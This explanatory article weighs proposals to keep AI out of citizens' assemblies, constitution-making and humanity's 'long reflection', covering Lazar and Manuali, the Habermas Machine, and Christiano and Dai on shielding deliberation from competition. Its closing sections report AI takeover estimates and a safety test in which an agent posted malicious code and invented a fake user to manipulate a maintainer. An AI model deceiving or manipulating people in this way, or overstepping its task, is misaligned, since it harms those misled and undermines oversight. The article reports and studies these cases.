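# AI-free deliberation: whether to keep AI out of human reflection on values, and what that would cost

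## What AI-free deliberation means and why it is proposed

AI-free deliberation is discussion of a public or moral question under a rule that fully or partly excludes artificial intelligence (AI). Writers have raised the idea for citizens' assemblies, for constitution-making, and for a much longer period in which humanity might work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. It became a practical matter with chatbots such as ChatGPT, because anyone with a phone can now ask one for facts, arguments, or help working out what they think.

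Snohomish County, in Washington State, for example, asked 40 residents chosen by lottery how its offices should use AI, after media reports about ChatGPT in local government had raised questions there about transparency. The residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the think tank New America's notice for a November 2026 event about the assembly. The County Council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the proposals, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, by the German democracy association Mehr Demokratie.

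Between weekends the members went home, where any of them could have consulted a chatbot. One might have wanted a plain explanation of how data centers affect the environment. Another might have wanted arguments against a proposal she disliked, or simply asked what the county ought to do. The advice would have come from the kind of product whose use the county was trying to decide on.

Proposals to forbid assembly members from using AI rest on several worries. An opinionated relative influences one member, but a popular chatbot could influence twenty in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel out when the group met again. Members who let AI weigh the evidence get less practice at weighing it themselves. Residents who never attended may also doubt that the recommendations are really the assembly's own. However, a ban may do the most harm to members who cannot follow the technical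 briefing and have no expert friend to ask.

### Deliberation and value reflection

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) set out three requirements for deliberation in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. People must give reasons for what they want the group to do, listen attentively and respectfully to others, and reach a shared decision. The result differs from an average of members' initial opinions because members are supposed to find and fix the weak points in one another's solutions.

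Value reflection is thinking, alone or with others, about what one should want or what a society should aim at. It overlaps with deliberation. For example, an assembly on abortion has to do both. But a committee can deliberate well about a bus timetable while hardly touching on values, and a person can reflect alone on what she owes to people not yet born.

Deliberation differs from bargaining in that the participants' wants are open to revision. In bargaining, each side treats its wants as settled and trades concessions, and the terms depend largely on which side has less to lose by walking away. Two parties can strike a good bargain without either understanding why the other wants what it wants.

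Persuasion is harder to separate from deliberation, since members of an assembly change one another's minds all the time and are meant to. In mere persuasion, the persuader has fixed the conclusion in advance and looks for whatever will bring the listener to it. The persuader may offer a good reason, which the listener can examine, and the exchange may then still serve deliberation. The persuader may also use manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases the listener holds a new view and can give reasons for it. This is a large part of why it is so difficult to judge how chatbots affect people's opinions.

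### Three settings

In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations, usually to a public authority. DemocracyNext puts the number of such assemblies and related forums at over 1,000 worldwide. Organisers balance the lottery so that the group resembles the population. Members first read briefing material and question experts, campaigners and people with direct experience of the issue. They then discuss the issue, much of the time in small groups with a facilitator, and decide on their recommendations by consensus or vote.

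A constitutional moment is a rare period in which a society sets or rewrites its basic rules. Mistakes made then are hard to undo because changing a constitutional clause often takes a supermajority or a referendum, while a parliament can repeal a bad statute the following year. A citizens' assembly can be part of such a moment, as in Ireland, where one considered the constitutional restriction on abortion before voters removed it in 2018. Its members heard testimony from people affected by the abortion laws. DemocracyNext counts that testimony among the assembly's most consequential moments and doubts that a generative model could have replaced it.

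The long reflection is a proposed long, stable period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both argued for it. Both are associated with effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. In Ord's scheme, as summarised in the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then reflects, and only then starts to realise its potential. Ord's book *The Precipice*, in a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, describes a humanity able to "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire".

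No one knows how long the reflection would take. Estimates collected on the EA Forum range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. AI might shorten the work, though perhaps only some of it. Stefan Torges, writing for the research organisation Forethought in November 2026, argued that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". There is also an objection to the plan of removing the great risks before reflecting. Removing them would probably require large, irreversible decisions about space, world government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to reflect on. If the objection is right, there will be no clear point at which to start excluding AI, because much will already have happened with its help.

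### What an exclusion rule has to settle

An AI-free deliberative space is a deliberation with a rule that bars some or all AI input. Under full exclusion, no participant or organiser may use AI at any stage. Under partial exclusion, they may use it for some tasks or stages, such as translation, but not for others, such as judging. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whom it binds, when it applies, what it covers and how long it lasts.

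Courts have already had to make these decisions for juries. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Conduct of jurors* (2025), a standard instruction for civil trials, forbids jurors to research the issues, parties, witnesses or attorneys by electronic means, including AI "such as ChatGPT". The ban applies at all hours, at home as well as in the courthouse, until the jurors return a verdict and the judge discharges them. The rule is clear, but it is an imperfect model for an assembly. Jurors find facts from evidence that others present to them, whereas assembly members have to decide what they want and may need to look for options themselves.

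The instruction binds only jurors, not attorneys or judges. The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi had to sort through AI-corrupted filings from both sides of one case, and that judges in two other federal courts issued decisions with factual errors linked to apparent AI use in chambers. An assembly's equivalents of attorneys and judges are the staff who write the briefing pack, the facilitators and the expert witnesses. A rule for members alone would not cover most of what they read and hear.

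Organisers also have to decide when to allow AI. They might permit chatbots while members are learning and forbid them once drafting begins, on the theory that it is harmless for AI to supply facts but not verdicts. But DemocracyNext warns that people who have explored a topic with a chatbot may arrive with answers rather than questions, which would be a reason to do the reverse and keep chatbots away until members have worked out what they want to know.

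Rules that allow AI for some tasks but not others leave some cases hard to classify. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-member assembly deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each member received an AI-produced summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. Excluding AI entirely would have required human translators for all seven languages or a common language that some members spoke badly. But a summary is a borderline case, because choosing what to leave out takes a little judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* also draws a boundary by task, for officials and politicians. Its guidelines cover chatbots that help people develop policy arguments, research a ministerial decision or draft a law, but not automated welfare rulings or images in election campaigns.

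What an AI ban demands of people depends mostly on how long it lasts. Most people could give up chatbots for the length of a trial. An assembly may run for months, and its members go on with their ordinary working lives between sessions. A ban covering a long reflection would have to bind people not yet born, who would never have agreed to it.

### Kinds of help, and routes of influence

What members would lose under a ban depends on what they would have used AI for. The clearest example is getting information. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions*, by a researcher who tested ChatGPT as a source of briefing material, suggests that members could also put questions to a language model instead of an expert. The researcher cautions that the tools carry risks and may need a human partner.

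AI can help with arguments in different ways. If a member cannot say why she holds a view, it might ask which experience or value she is drawing on. It might instead turn her rough note into a polished case for her to present as her own. DemocracyNext welcomes the questioning but objects to the ghostwriting, because then the member has not done the reasoning herself. A rule against "help with arguments" would forbid both.

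The third sort of help is with self-understanding. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) studied 1,173 people in the United States in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some reflected with a chatbot instructed to structure their thinking without steering it, some reflected unaided, and some did not reflect at all. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index, a measure of how people argue, than groups that did not reflect, and 0.27 higher than groups that reflected unaided. These gains were modest and were greatest where members disagreed. The index does not measure whether a group's conclusions were sound. Because the two gaps are close in size, unaided reflection seems to have achieved very little, which is evidence against expecting it to work as well as reflection with a chatbot.

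AI also reaches participants in three ways. The most visible is their own use of it, at home or discreetly during sessions. The second is organisers' use, which includes AI mediation, where a system moderates the discussion, summarises it or drafts statements of common ground. The third is indirect influence through other people, texts or habits formed earlier. For example, a member who never uses a chatbot during the assembly may still repeat what her husband read to her from one over breakfast.

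Few members will arrive without having used AI. Before a 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, the organisers surveyed 734 residents and found that 87% had already used at least one AI tool, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Rapport Assemblée Citoyenne IA 2025*. The New Mexico Supreme Court tells jurors that they need not ignore their professional and educational backgrounds. Jurors could hardly set those backgrounds aside, and for a growing number of people they include years of conversation with AI.

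### How developed the proposals are

No published design in English, French or German appears to specify how a citizens' assembly would exclude AI entirely, including whom the rule would bind, which stages it would cover and how it would be enforced. Authors who want AI kept out mostly want to exclude it from particular functions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) would keep language models "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes" but see a use for them in the informal public sphere, where citizens seek information and hold leaders to account.

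The phrase "AI-free" can mislead, because it doesn't always mean a ban on AI. The Conversation's *It's time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces*, published while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, includes a manifesto for "AI-free sanctuaries". It calls for individuals to have the right to opt out of AI in sensitive areas without penalty, and states that this does not imply prohibition. Such a right would protect people who want to think without AI, but it would not stop others in the same room from using it. Much of the practical work also remains to be done, and DemocracyNext lists guidance for assembly members about AI as future work.

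The positions differ in how large a role they give AI. Lazar and Manuali would keep it out of formal democratic decisions. Others would shield constitution-making and the long reflection from AI. Paul Christiano's proposal to separate deliberation from competition has a related aim, though he expects trustworthy AI to help separate them. DemocracyNext would admit tools that leave members' own skills intact. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to support deliberation widely while humans keep the choice. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes furthest in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposing that well-tested AI systems do the moral reflection and make most high-stakes decisions. These writers disagree about how much AI changes people's views, whether that change is harmful, what a group loses by working without AI,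 whether participants would obey a ban, and how much AI influence would remain if they did.

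## The case for keeping AI out of democratic decisions

Lazar and Manuali, philosophers at the Australian National University and the University of Michigan, make the most systematic argument for excluding language models from formal decisions. They argue that democracy is valuable partly because people do certain things themselves, and that a model would take those things away from people even if it did them flawlessly.

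### Four roles and six values

Lazar and Manuali consider four proposed uses of language models. A model can summarise text, such as thousands of submissions to a public consultation. It can aggregate many opinions into one group position. It can represent a person by predicting how she would judge a choice she hasn't been asked about. And it can facilitate discussion by moderating it or by suggesting more courteous wording to someone about to post.

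Researchers have tried all of these roles. Facilitation looks the mildest. According to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), chat interventions during political conversations improved how participants saw the conversations without changing their policy attitudes. Representation goes furthest. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe simulations that modelled people's behaviour with 85% accuracy, based on a long interview with each person. Work on this role continues, and *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* treats earlier systems' reliance on humans for every contribution as a limitation.

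Lazar and Manuali test the roles against six democratic values:

- equality: citizens have equal power over the decisions that bind them
- authorisation: those who exercise power have the right to do so from the people subject to it
- participation: citizens take part in governing themselves
- conciliation: people who disagree deeply reach decisions by a procedure that the losers can accept
- transformation: taking part changes people, including what they want
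- collective intelligence: people who pool what they know decide better than they would alone

A capable model can help most with collective intelligence, which concerns the quality of the decision. The other values mostly concern how people reach that decision and how the process benefits them.

Aggregation fails conciliation most clearly. Even without AI, reasonable ways of adding up opinions can give different winners. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options. Four voters prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, two prefer *b* to *c* to *a*, and one prefers *c* to *b* to *a*. If the option with the most first places wins, *a* wins. If each voter instead gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last, *b* wins with 9 points to *a*'s 8. The supporters of *a* can accept this result if the group chose the points rule beforehand and they can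 check the sums.

Suppose the seven voters each write a paragraph and a model combines them into a single group position. The text gives some weight to each view, but nobody can say how much, and the losers have little reason to think the weighting was fair. Lazar and Manuali argue that people with competing interests and values need fair, transparent procedures to reconcile them, and that a model could displace those procedures. The problem is smaller where participants vote on the model's drafts, because they can see how one draft beat another, though they still can't see why the model offered those drafts and no others.

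A public might deliberate and then decide to let a model do its aggregating. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* allows bargaining and even secret executive operations if someone justifies their use at some point in a deliberative process. Revel and Pénigaud answer that people cannot commit themselves to something they do not understand. That claim is too strong as stated, because few voters could explain the formula that turns their votes into seats. But a voter who distrusts the formula can find someone to work through it with her, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

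Lazar and Manuali are much less worried about AI in the informal public sphere, where people's conclusions are not binding. A model that helps a tenant understand a planning application or a reporter search council minutes takes no decision away from anyone.

### Who can answer for a claim

Deliberative theory offers a separate argument, based on who the participants must be. *Democratic legitimacy and deliberative theory* quotes Joshua Cohen's 1989 test, that a legitimate outcome could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". In *An Interview with Amy Gutmann*, Gutmann (2001) describes citizens, or their accountable representatives, giving one another reasons that each can accept. Participants must both give reasons and answer to them. If a member tells the group that a new road is worth the noise, someone who lives beside it can ask her why, and she replies as a person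 subject to the same decision.

Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, argues that a language model cannot take a human speaker's place. He draws on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher behind much of this tradition. For Habermas, anyone who speaks in earnest implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is right by norms she shares with her listeners, and that she means it. Her listeners can challenge each claim. A model's claims to truth derive from its training texts. It shares no social life with its listeners that could ground common norms, and it has no conduct against which they could check its sincerity. Monti concludes that language models are authors, because they produce original text, but not communicative agents.

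Some of these arguments are now dated. Monti thought that AI systems might soon engage more directly with the world. They now search, run code and carry out long tasks, so listeners can compare what they say with at least some of what they do. Revel and Pénigaud's doubt that models can maintain a coherent persona is also an empirical claim about the systems of 2025. Their other point, that a model has nothing at stake when it produces a plausible justification for whatever it has just done, depends less on the technology. A judge who misapplies a principle, by contrast, has failed at something that ought to matter to her, and others can blame her for it.

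How much the argument excludes depends on what accountability means. In one sense, people are accountable if others can punish them, as voters can punish a government. Assembly members are not accountable in this sense, since nobody can vote them out, and *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) describes the formal unaccountability of ordinary citizens as part of what makes rule democratic. *Reason-Giving and Accountability* (Staszewski, 2009) develops another sense, in which public officials must give explanations that free and equal citizens with different interests could reasonably accept. A language model can produce such explanations, though they may have little to do with how it arrived at its output. The clearest difference between an assembly member and a model is that the member has to live with the decision.

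Even supporters of AI in deliberation accept part of this case. Enríquez and colleagues say that mutual justification, empathy and changes in what people want require human engagement. They would use AI to make information easier to access and leave the slow work of thinking it over to the participants.

### Systems that write consensus

Critics have concentrated on the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group to agree on. Its developers tested it on more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant privately writes an opinion. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rate them. The participants then rank a selection of the statements, comment on the winning one and rank a revised set.

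Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, counts only four times when a participant does anything, two for writing and two for rating. The participants never talk to one another. If one of them changes her mind, she does so in response to a draft that an algorithm predicted the group would accept, rather than to a fellow citizen's argument. Palomo Hernández compares the process to a factory that splits a complex job into simple repetitive tasks, so that people end up serving the machine by supplying it with opinions.

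The procedure also has to end in an agreed statement, so it cannot end with a finding that the participants' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández points out that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" and asked only that people argue in a spirit open to agreement. Human assemblies, by contrast, can fail to reach agreement. The residents of Snohomish County, for example, did not approve every proposal in front of them.

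An earlier version of the system, from 2022, chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, so a statement could win even if one member strongly disagreed with it. For example, if four people rate a draft 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 and a fifth rates it 1, it averages 5 and beats a draft that everyone rates 4. The developers also considered maximising the agreement of the most dissatisfied member and argued that the results would be similar, although in this example the other draft would win. Palomo Hernández objects that both rules take preferences as fixed and look for the text that fits them best, whereas deliberation gives people a chance to work out what their preferences should be. This objection is a little unfair to the later system, in which participants read and comment on a group statement between rounds and can change their minds.

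*Computation and Deliberation*, by the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra in Communications of the ACM, objects that the machine's developers recorded agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another more. People may learn what their opponents care about through the friction that the machine removes. Sætra also worries that participants who think AI-written statements are neutral will read them less critically.

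These are mostly criticisms of one design, and Palomo Hernández says he studied what DeepMind published, not the tool in use. An organiser could address several of them by having members argue face to face over a machine-drafted statement. It would be harder to make the system leave a disagreement unresolved, because its developers built it to produce agreement. Privacy also has an advantage, since people who write alone are less exposed to pressure to conform. Revel and Pénigaud note that the bonds members form over months together can produce conformity as well as concern for the common good.

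### Conflicts between values that have no resolution

A more radical objection comes from value pluralism, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. As *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains it, liberty, equality, justice, mercy and other basic values share no common scale on which they could be ranked. In some conflicts between them, every resolution gives up something important. People may therefore still disagree even when they understand one another perfectly.

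Suppose a hospital has one donated liver and two patients who need it. One will die sooner without it, and the other would gain more years from it. Better listening won't settle who should get it. Every member of a committee could sign a statement that urgency and benefit both matter, and they would still have to choose between the patients.

Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, applies Berlin's view to the Habermas Machine. If some conflicts are permanent, democracy has to manage them, which it does by letting the losers form an opposition, go to court and try again at the next election. A system built for convergence wrongly assumes that the goal is agreement. Wichers calls this problem "categorical", meaning that better training would not fix it. openDemocracy's *The purpose of deliberative democracy part 2* makes a milder claim about disputes over scarce organs and health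 care, that deliberation often cannot resolve them but can help people who lose out accept the decision as legitimate.

This is an argument against aiming for consensus much more than against using AI. For questions of this kind, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) proposes aiming for meta-consensus, in which participants still disagree about what to do but share an understanding of why they disagree. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) likewise counts clarifying a conflict as a good result. A model could help with either. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) applies the pluralist idea to AI systems by requiring that they not hide a disagreement by echoing the user's opinion. Wichers herself says that she is not arguing against all use of AI in democracy, and she would let it map lines of conflict for politicians and citizens.

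Not all disagreements are of Berlin's kind. Neighbours who quarrel over a cycle lane may find that they want the same street but had different beliefs about parking. A tool that looks for common ground would serve them well. But nobody can be sure beforehand which kind of disagreement a group has, and a system that must always produce a statement will not reveal it.

### A member's private chatbot

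The arguments so far concern AI with an official part in the procedure. A member who asks a chatbot at home to explain a tax proposal still speaks in her own name, ranks the options herself and lives with the result. Monti would allow AI contributions to public discussion if the people who bring them in disclose their source and are ready to defend them. He wants stricter disclosure in formal procedures, where the speakers should largely be the people the outcome affects. That condition would rule out a chatbot speaking for itself but not a member who had consulted one. Wichers followed something like Monti's rule. Her editors at Noema disclose that she used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find and summarise sources and work through her notes, and that the arguments and any errors are her own.

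Some private use of AI would fail the second condition. If a member reads out an AI-written paragraph and cannot explain it, the other members have nobody to question about it. The same problem arises when a member reads out a lobby group's leaflet, and assemblies do not usually forbid members to read leaflets.

The concerns about representation return if enough members rely on the same system. If half the members vote as one chatbot advises, its advice has determined half the votes, although no one authorised it to represent anybody. How likely this is depends on how much chatbots change people's opinions and whether regular users lose the habit of judging for themselves. Those are empirical questions, so a ban on private use needs evidence from outside democratic theory.

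### Experts and facilitators

Human advisers fail some of the same tests. A hydrologist from another city who advises an assembly on flood defences will not be flooded if she is wrong, and no resident chose her. A facilitator decides who speaks next and when the group has talked for long enough. Revel and Pénigaud consider dependence on sponsors and organisers the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, because organisers pick the experts, set the priorities and control the pace. Members then tend to treat the question they are given as a mathematical problem, without asking whether it is the right question. Palomo Hernández concedes that many of his criticisms of the Habermas Machine also apply to other orchestrated forms of deliberation, though he thinks AI makes the faults worse.

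The hydrologist has a name and a reputation. Members can cross-examine her, call a second hydrologist who disagrees, and complain to the organisers, who can decline to invite her again. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that people can hold a human summariser accountable but not a model.

An organiser might address this by making a named person accountable for the AI's output. In Esch-sur-Alzette, where a facilitator reviewed the AI-produced summaries, members had someone to complain to. This works if the reviewer can recognise a mistake, as a facilitator who has sat through the day's discussion probably can. Someone reviewing a summary of 10,000 written submissions would have to read a large share of them to know what the model had left out, and the summary would then save her little work. If she didn't read them, she would be nominally accountable for omissions she couldn't detect.

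### Formal and informal spheres

Lazar and Manuali allow informal use of AI, which raises a difficulty because the same people belong to both the formal and informal spheres. They concede in a footnote that there is "no bright line" between the two.

In Revel and Pénigaud's account of Habermas, people in cafés, unions, opinion columns and online arguments discover problems and reasons without any pressure to decide. Parliaments, courts and agencies turn the resulting public opinion into binding decisions and justify them to citizens. These institutions earn their legitimacy partly by responding to the informal discussion. So if AI changes that discussion, a healthy democracy will carry the change into its laws.

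There can be few steps between an AI system and a political decision. Before Japan's lower-house election of 2026, a new party called Team Mirai ran a chatbot that took more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions. These helped the party notice a sizeable minority who doubted the tax cuts its rivals were promising. The party adopted their position and won 11 seats. Wichers approves of this, because politicians still chose what to stand for and voters could respond when they voted. But the chatbot's code contained a list of blocked terms, and the chatbot was built on Claude, whose limits Anthropic had set. These restrictions may have filtered out some concerns before any politician could consider them.

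Wichers also reports a study by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall of the same election. Five major chatbots consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to simulated voters with left-leaning views, even though more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The chatbots could read the Communist Party's newspaper, while most large news outlets had blocked AI companies from collecting their pages. The study shows that several competing chatbots can lean the same way, which makes it less likely that informal discussion will correct the errors of any one of them. Because the voters were simulated, it doesn't show that any real votes changed.

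The distinction is easier to defend if it separates acts rather than people. If a legislator hears an AI-written argument two days before a vote, her opponents have time to attack it, and she still has to explain her vote. She would be in a much worse position if a model's summary were her only source on what the public thought.

It is hard to say whether these arguments would keep AI out of citizens' assemblies. Revel and Pénigaud welcome AI syntheses that help a public understand itself but reject using them to make binding decisions. The Snohomish County Council had promised to respond to its assembly's recommendations but not to follow them, so by that standard assembly members could have used AI to draft them. But the county had convened the residents and set their question. If that makes the assembly a formal procedure, Lazar and Manuali's argument would keep AI out of it.

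## The case for shielding long-term reflection and constitution-making

A county council can ignore an assembly's advice, and voters can remove a council that follows bad advice. But advocates of a long reflection are concerned with decisions that nobody could reverse, such as who may claim the resources of other star systems, or which values should guide the AI systems that run an economy. Lazar and Manuali ask who has the right to decide, while advocates of a long reflection worry more that people will decide with values that rivalry or technology has distorted, and that the result will last.

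### What MacAskill and Ord proposed

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes interviews in which MacAskill explains the idea. He notes that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery as a precondition of a good life for some. MacAskill infers that people today probably make equally deep moral mistakes without knowing which of their views are wrong. He therefore thinks they should keep their options open and put real effort into moral inquiry. Once humanity had reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing, perhaps ten billion people could spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. For a civilisation that may last billions of years, he says, this would be like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

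MacAskill would have AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences from which people could learn, while humans made the judgements. He allowed that people might hand the judging to AI gradually, over a very long time. But he called it "quite a reckless thing to do" for a society whose obedient AI systems already run the economy to simply tell them to find out what is right and do it. As a rule for deliberation, his proposal would partly exclude AI, allowing it to argue but not to judge.

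He has since written more about the benefits of AI advice in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), where he guesses that societies are more likely to fail by relying on it too little than too much, because decision-makers may distrust it or adopt it too slowly. But he also expects AI companies to want models whose moral judgements are predictable, close to the status quo and unlikely to cause controversy. Such a model would be poorly suited to an inquiry that starts from the suspicion that ordinary moral views are badly wrong. For example, a model trained on the conventional opinion of Aristotle's Athens would have offered few arguments against slavery.

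Ord's version is less like an organised research project. He restated it in a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an essay by Wei Dai, who has long written about such questions on the forum LessWrong. Ord describes a messy process of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. It has gone on for thousands of years, and he thinks humanity shouldn't cut it off now. He is wary of formalising it because a formal procedure might get stuck. Dai told him he had always wondered whether the reflection was supposed to come before or after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If it comes before, people have to hold back AI for centuries, whereas if it comes after, they will have superhuman advisers and will need a reason to refuse their help.

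Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, and easily misled by flattery or plausible-sounding philosophical arguments. If he is right, a tireless and articulate AI adviser could lead people to a false conclusion even if it sincerely meant to help. One commenter on his essay adds that moral progress seems to come from many people with different blind spots correcting one another. If society hands much of its thinking to AI, a few very prolific and similar systems will dominate that exchange. But Dai also thinks people can go badly wrong by themselves, which limits how far his argument supports excluding AI. He wants a long process of repairing human flaws, and he isn't sure it would succeed.

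Ord and Dai also disagree about the order. Ord's book puts safety before reflection, but Dai doubts that humanity could be secure while people still have these flaws, since they might end the process early out of collective overconfidence.

### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, proposed a different way to protect reflection. He suggested separating deliberation, including private reflection, from competition, such as making money, fighting wars and running political campaigns.

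Competition changes the competitors. A political party trying to win the next election picks the slogans that spread best, and after twenty years its members may believe them. Christiano feared that competition would also push people to delegate to whichever AI was available first. People free to deliberate would delegate only when they trusted an AI system's judgement more than their own.

Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who would both like time to think. They could agree to stop competing, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, because a factory built now would give its owner an advantage later. Christiano thought this was a lot to ask and looked for a less demanding arrangement. Alice and Bob could each entrust their money and defence to an AI system that does what its owner intends. The two systems would trade, invest and if necessary fight, while Alice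 and Bob lived in safety and worked out what they wanted. They would then tell their systems how to use the influence they had gained. Alice and Bob would lose little by staying out of the contest, because by then a human's own efforts would hardly affect it. The contest would still determine how much each of them controlled, but it would no longer shape what they wanted.

The scheme depends on AI that reliably does what its owner intends. Without such AI, Alice's best strategy may be to build systems that pursue their own success, which in the long run would compete with her too. Humanity's values would then depend on which goals the most capable AI systems tend to pursue. Christiano thought the question of what people really want was hard enough without letting the answer depend on which values are easiest to give a machine.

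Christiano expected technology to advance very quickly, and he wanted people to be able to ignore some of it. They might learn how to make themselves much cleverer and still decide to wait. He argued that the moral changes we know and trust come from many people thinking and talking, refining their norms and raising new generations. A woman who redesigned her mind in an afternoon would have trouble telling whether her values had improved, because she would be judging them with the new mind. Christiano wanted people to change the things they dislike about themselves piece by piece.

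### Persuasion and the discipline of competition

Christiano admitted that persuasion can be part of both deliberation and competition. If two people, Alice and Bob, talk, Bob may teach Alice something or manipulate her. Each therefore has a motive to become smarter faster than the other, even by relying on AI they don't trust. They could separate and think alone for a long time, but they would stop learning from each other, and when they met again neither could be sure the other had not turned hostile. Christiano suggested early agreements against manipulation and mentioned more exotic remedies, such as sharing details of what each had done while apart, but he expected the problem to remain messy.

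A commenter on his proposal went further, arguing that if persuasion becomes powerful enough, small groups whose members trust one another could still deliberate, but outsiders would suspect manipulation and ignore their conclusions. A monastery can work that way, but a reflection on behalf of all humanity needs people outside the group to take its conclusions seriously.

Slow deliberation also puts the weaker party at risk. While Alice and Bob deliberate at a comfortable pace, their AI systems compete at full speed, and it may become obvious who has won before they agree on anything. Both would have liked to promise each other respectful treatment while neither knew the result, but the winner has much less reason to make that promise once the result is clear.

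Christiano's last difficulty is that competition penalises bad thinking, so a shelter from competition would protect bad thinkers too. In his examples, Alice never thinks seriously about what to do with her resources. Bob's community reasons so badly that it constantly makes factual errors and reaches insane conclusions about what to do. Charlie is careless and, given enough time, will build a dangerous AI system or drive himself mad. All three would ordinarily lose ground to more careful people, but a perfect shelter would let them keep everything they had. Christiano thought careful deliberators could look for choices that would make them lose in open competition and ask whether they endorsed those choices anyway. He also hoped for safer kinds of competition, such as states trying to be good places to live.

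Dai replied that the problem might be much larger, since competition was perhaps the only reason deliberation had progressed as far as it had. He wrote that modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies conquered others or copied them to avoid conquest. Without that pressure, standards might drift at random, as clothing fashions do, because people also use beliefs to signal who they are. His contemporary examples of decline included people close to him who had become certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen. Christiano answered that he saw little empirical support for permanent, widespread decline, and that violence and insecure property were essential to many of the scenarios where things got much worse. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence on whether decline would be permanent.

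Dai thought that failures of deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to hard ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. By his figures, shielding deliberation from all competitive discipline would lose about 5% of the future's value, which might be worth accepting to avoid the distortions of competition. On Dai's view, the loss could be far larger. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and they differ mostly because the two men were not equally confident that people eventually recover from bad ideas.

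Excluding AI would do little about the drift that concerned Dai. He blamed some of it on cable news and social media, which unintentionally changed how people reason. AI may do the same, but a group that kept it out would still be exposed to fashion, status-seeking and its own mistakes. Another commenter asked whether people would keep thinking hard once AI was competing on their behalf, since much of what they now say and think helps them win status, allies and careers.

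### The guard problem

Christiano's shelter needs AI to guard it. Alice can think in peace only if her AI system can protect her from everyone else's, including those of rivals who have no interest in reflection. Her deliberation could be AI-free in the sense that she never consults a chatbot about her values, but she would still depend on AI for her safety, her income and probably her news of the outside world. A rule excluding AI from her deliberation would not cover the AI that guards her, which could harm her without joining the discussion if it were disloyal.

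Even an AI system that loyally guarded its owner's reflection would have to interrupt it. One commenter observed that in a strange enough situation, an owner's intentions may be unclear even to her. Suppose a rival offers Alice's system a treaty that would make her much safer but forbid her from ever settling beyond the solar system. The system cannot guess what she would want, because she has put off deciding. It has to ask her, and she has to decide within a week, though she had hoped to take fifty years. The way the system describes the offer may also influence her answer.

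In 2021 Christiano expected explosive growth and something close to the limits of technology within 50 to 100 years, and potentially much sooner. He pictured biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation, though he told a commenter that even this might not be realistic. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an individual is to stop the US military.

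Christiano gave more specific estimates a few days later in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if development did not slow. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. An AI acting as guard would then have to help design the methods that keep it loyal.

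In the lectures, according to Field, Christiano described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute to show what a bad guard might do. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When the project's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a false second user to argue that the request was reasonable. Its task was technical, but it manipulated a human discussion because that discussion was an obstacle. A system guarding a deliberation could have similar reasons to interfere with it.

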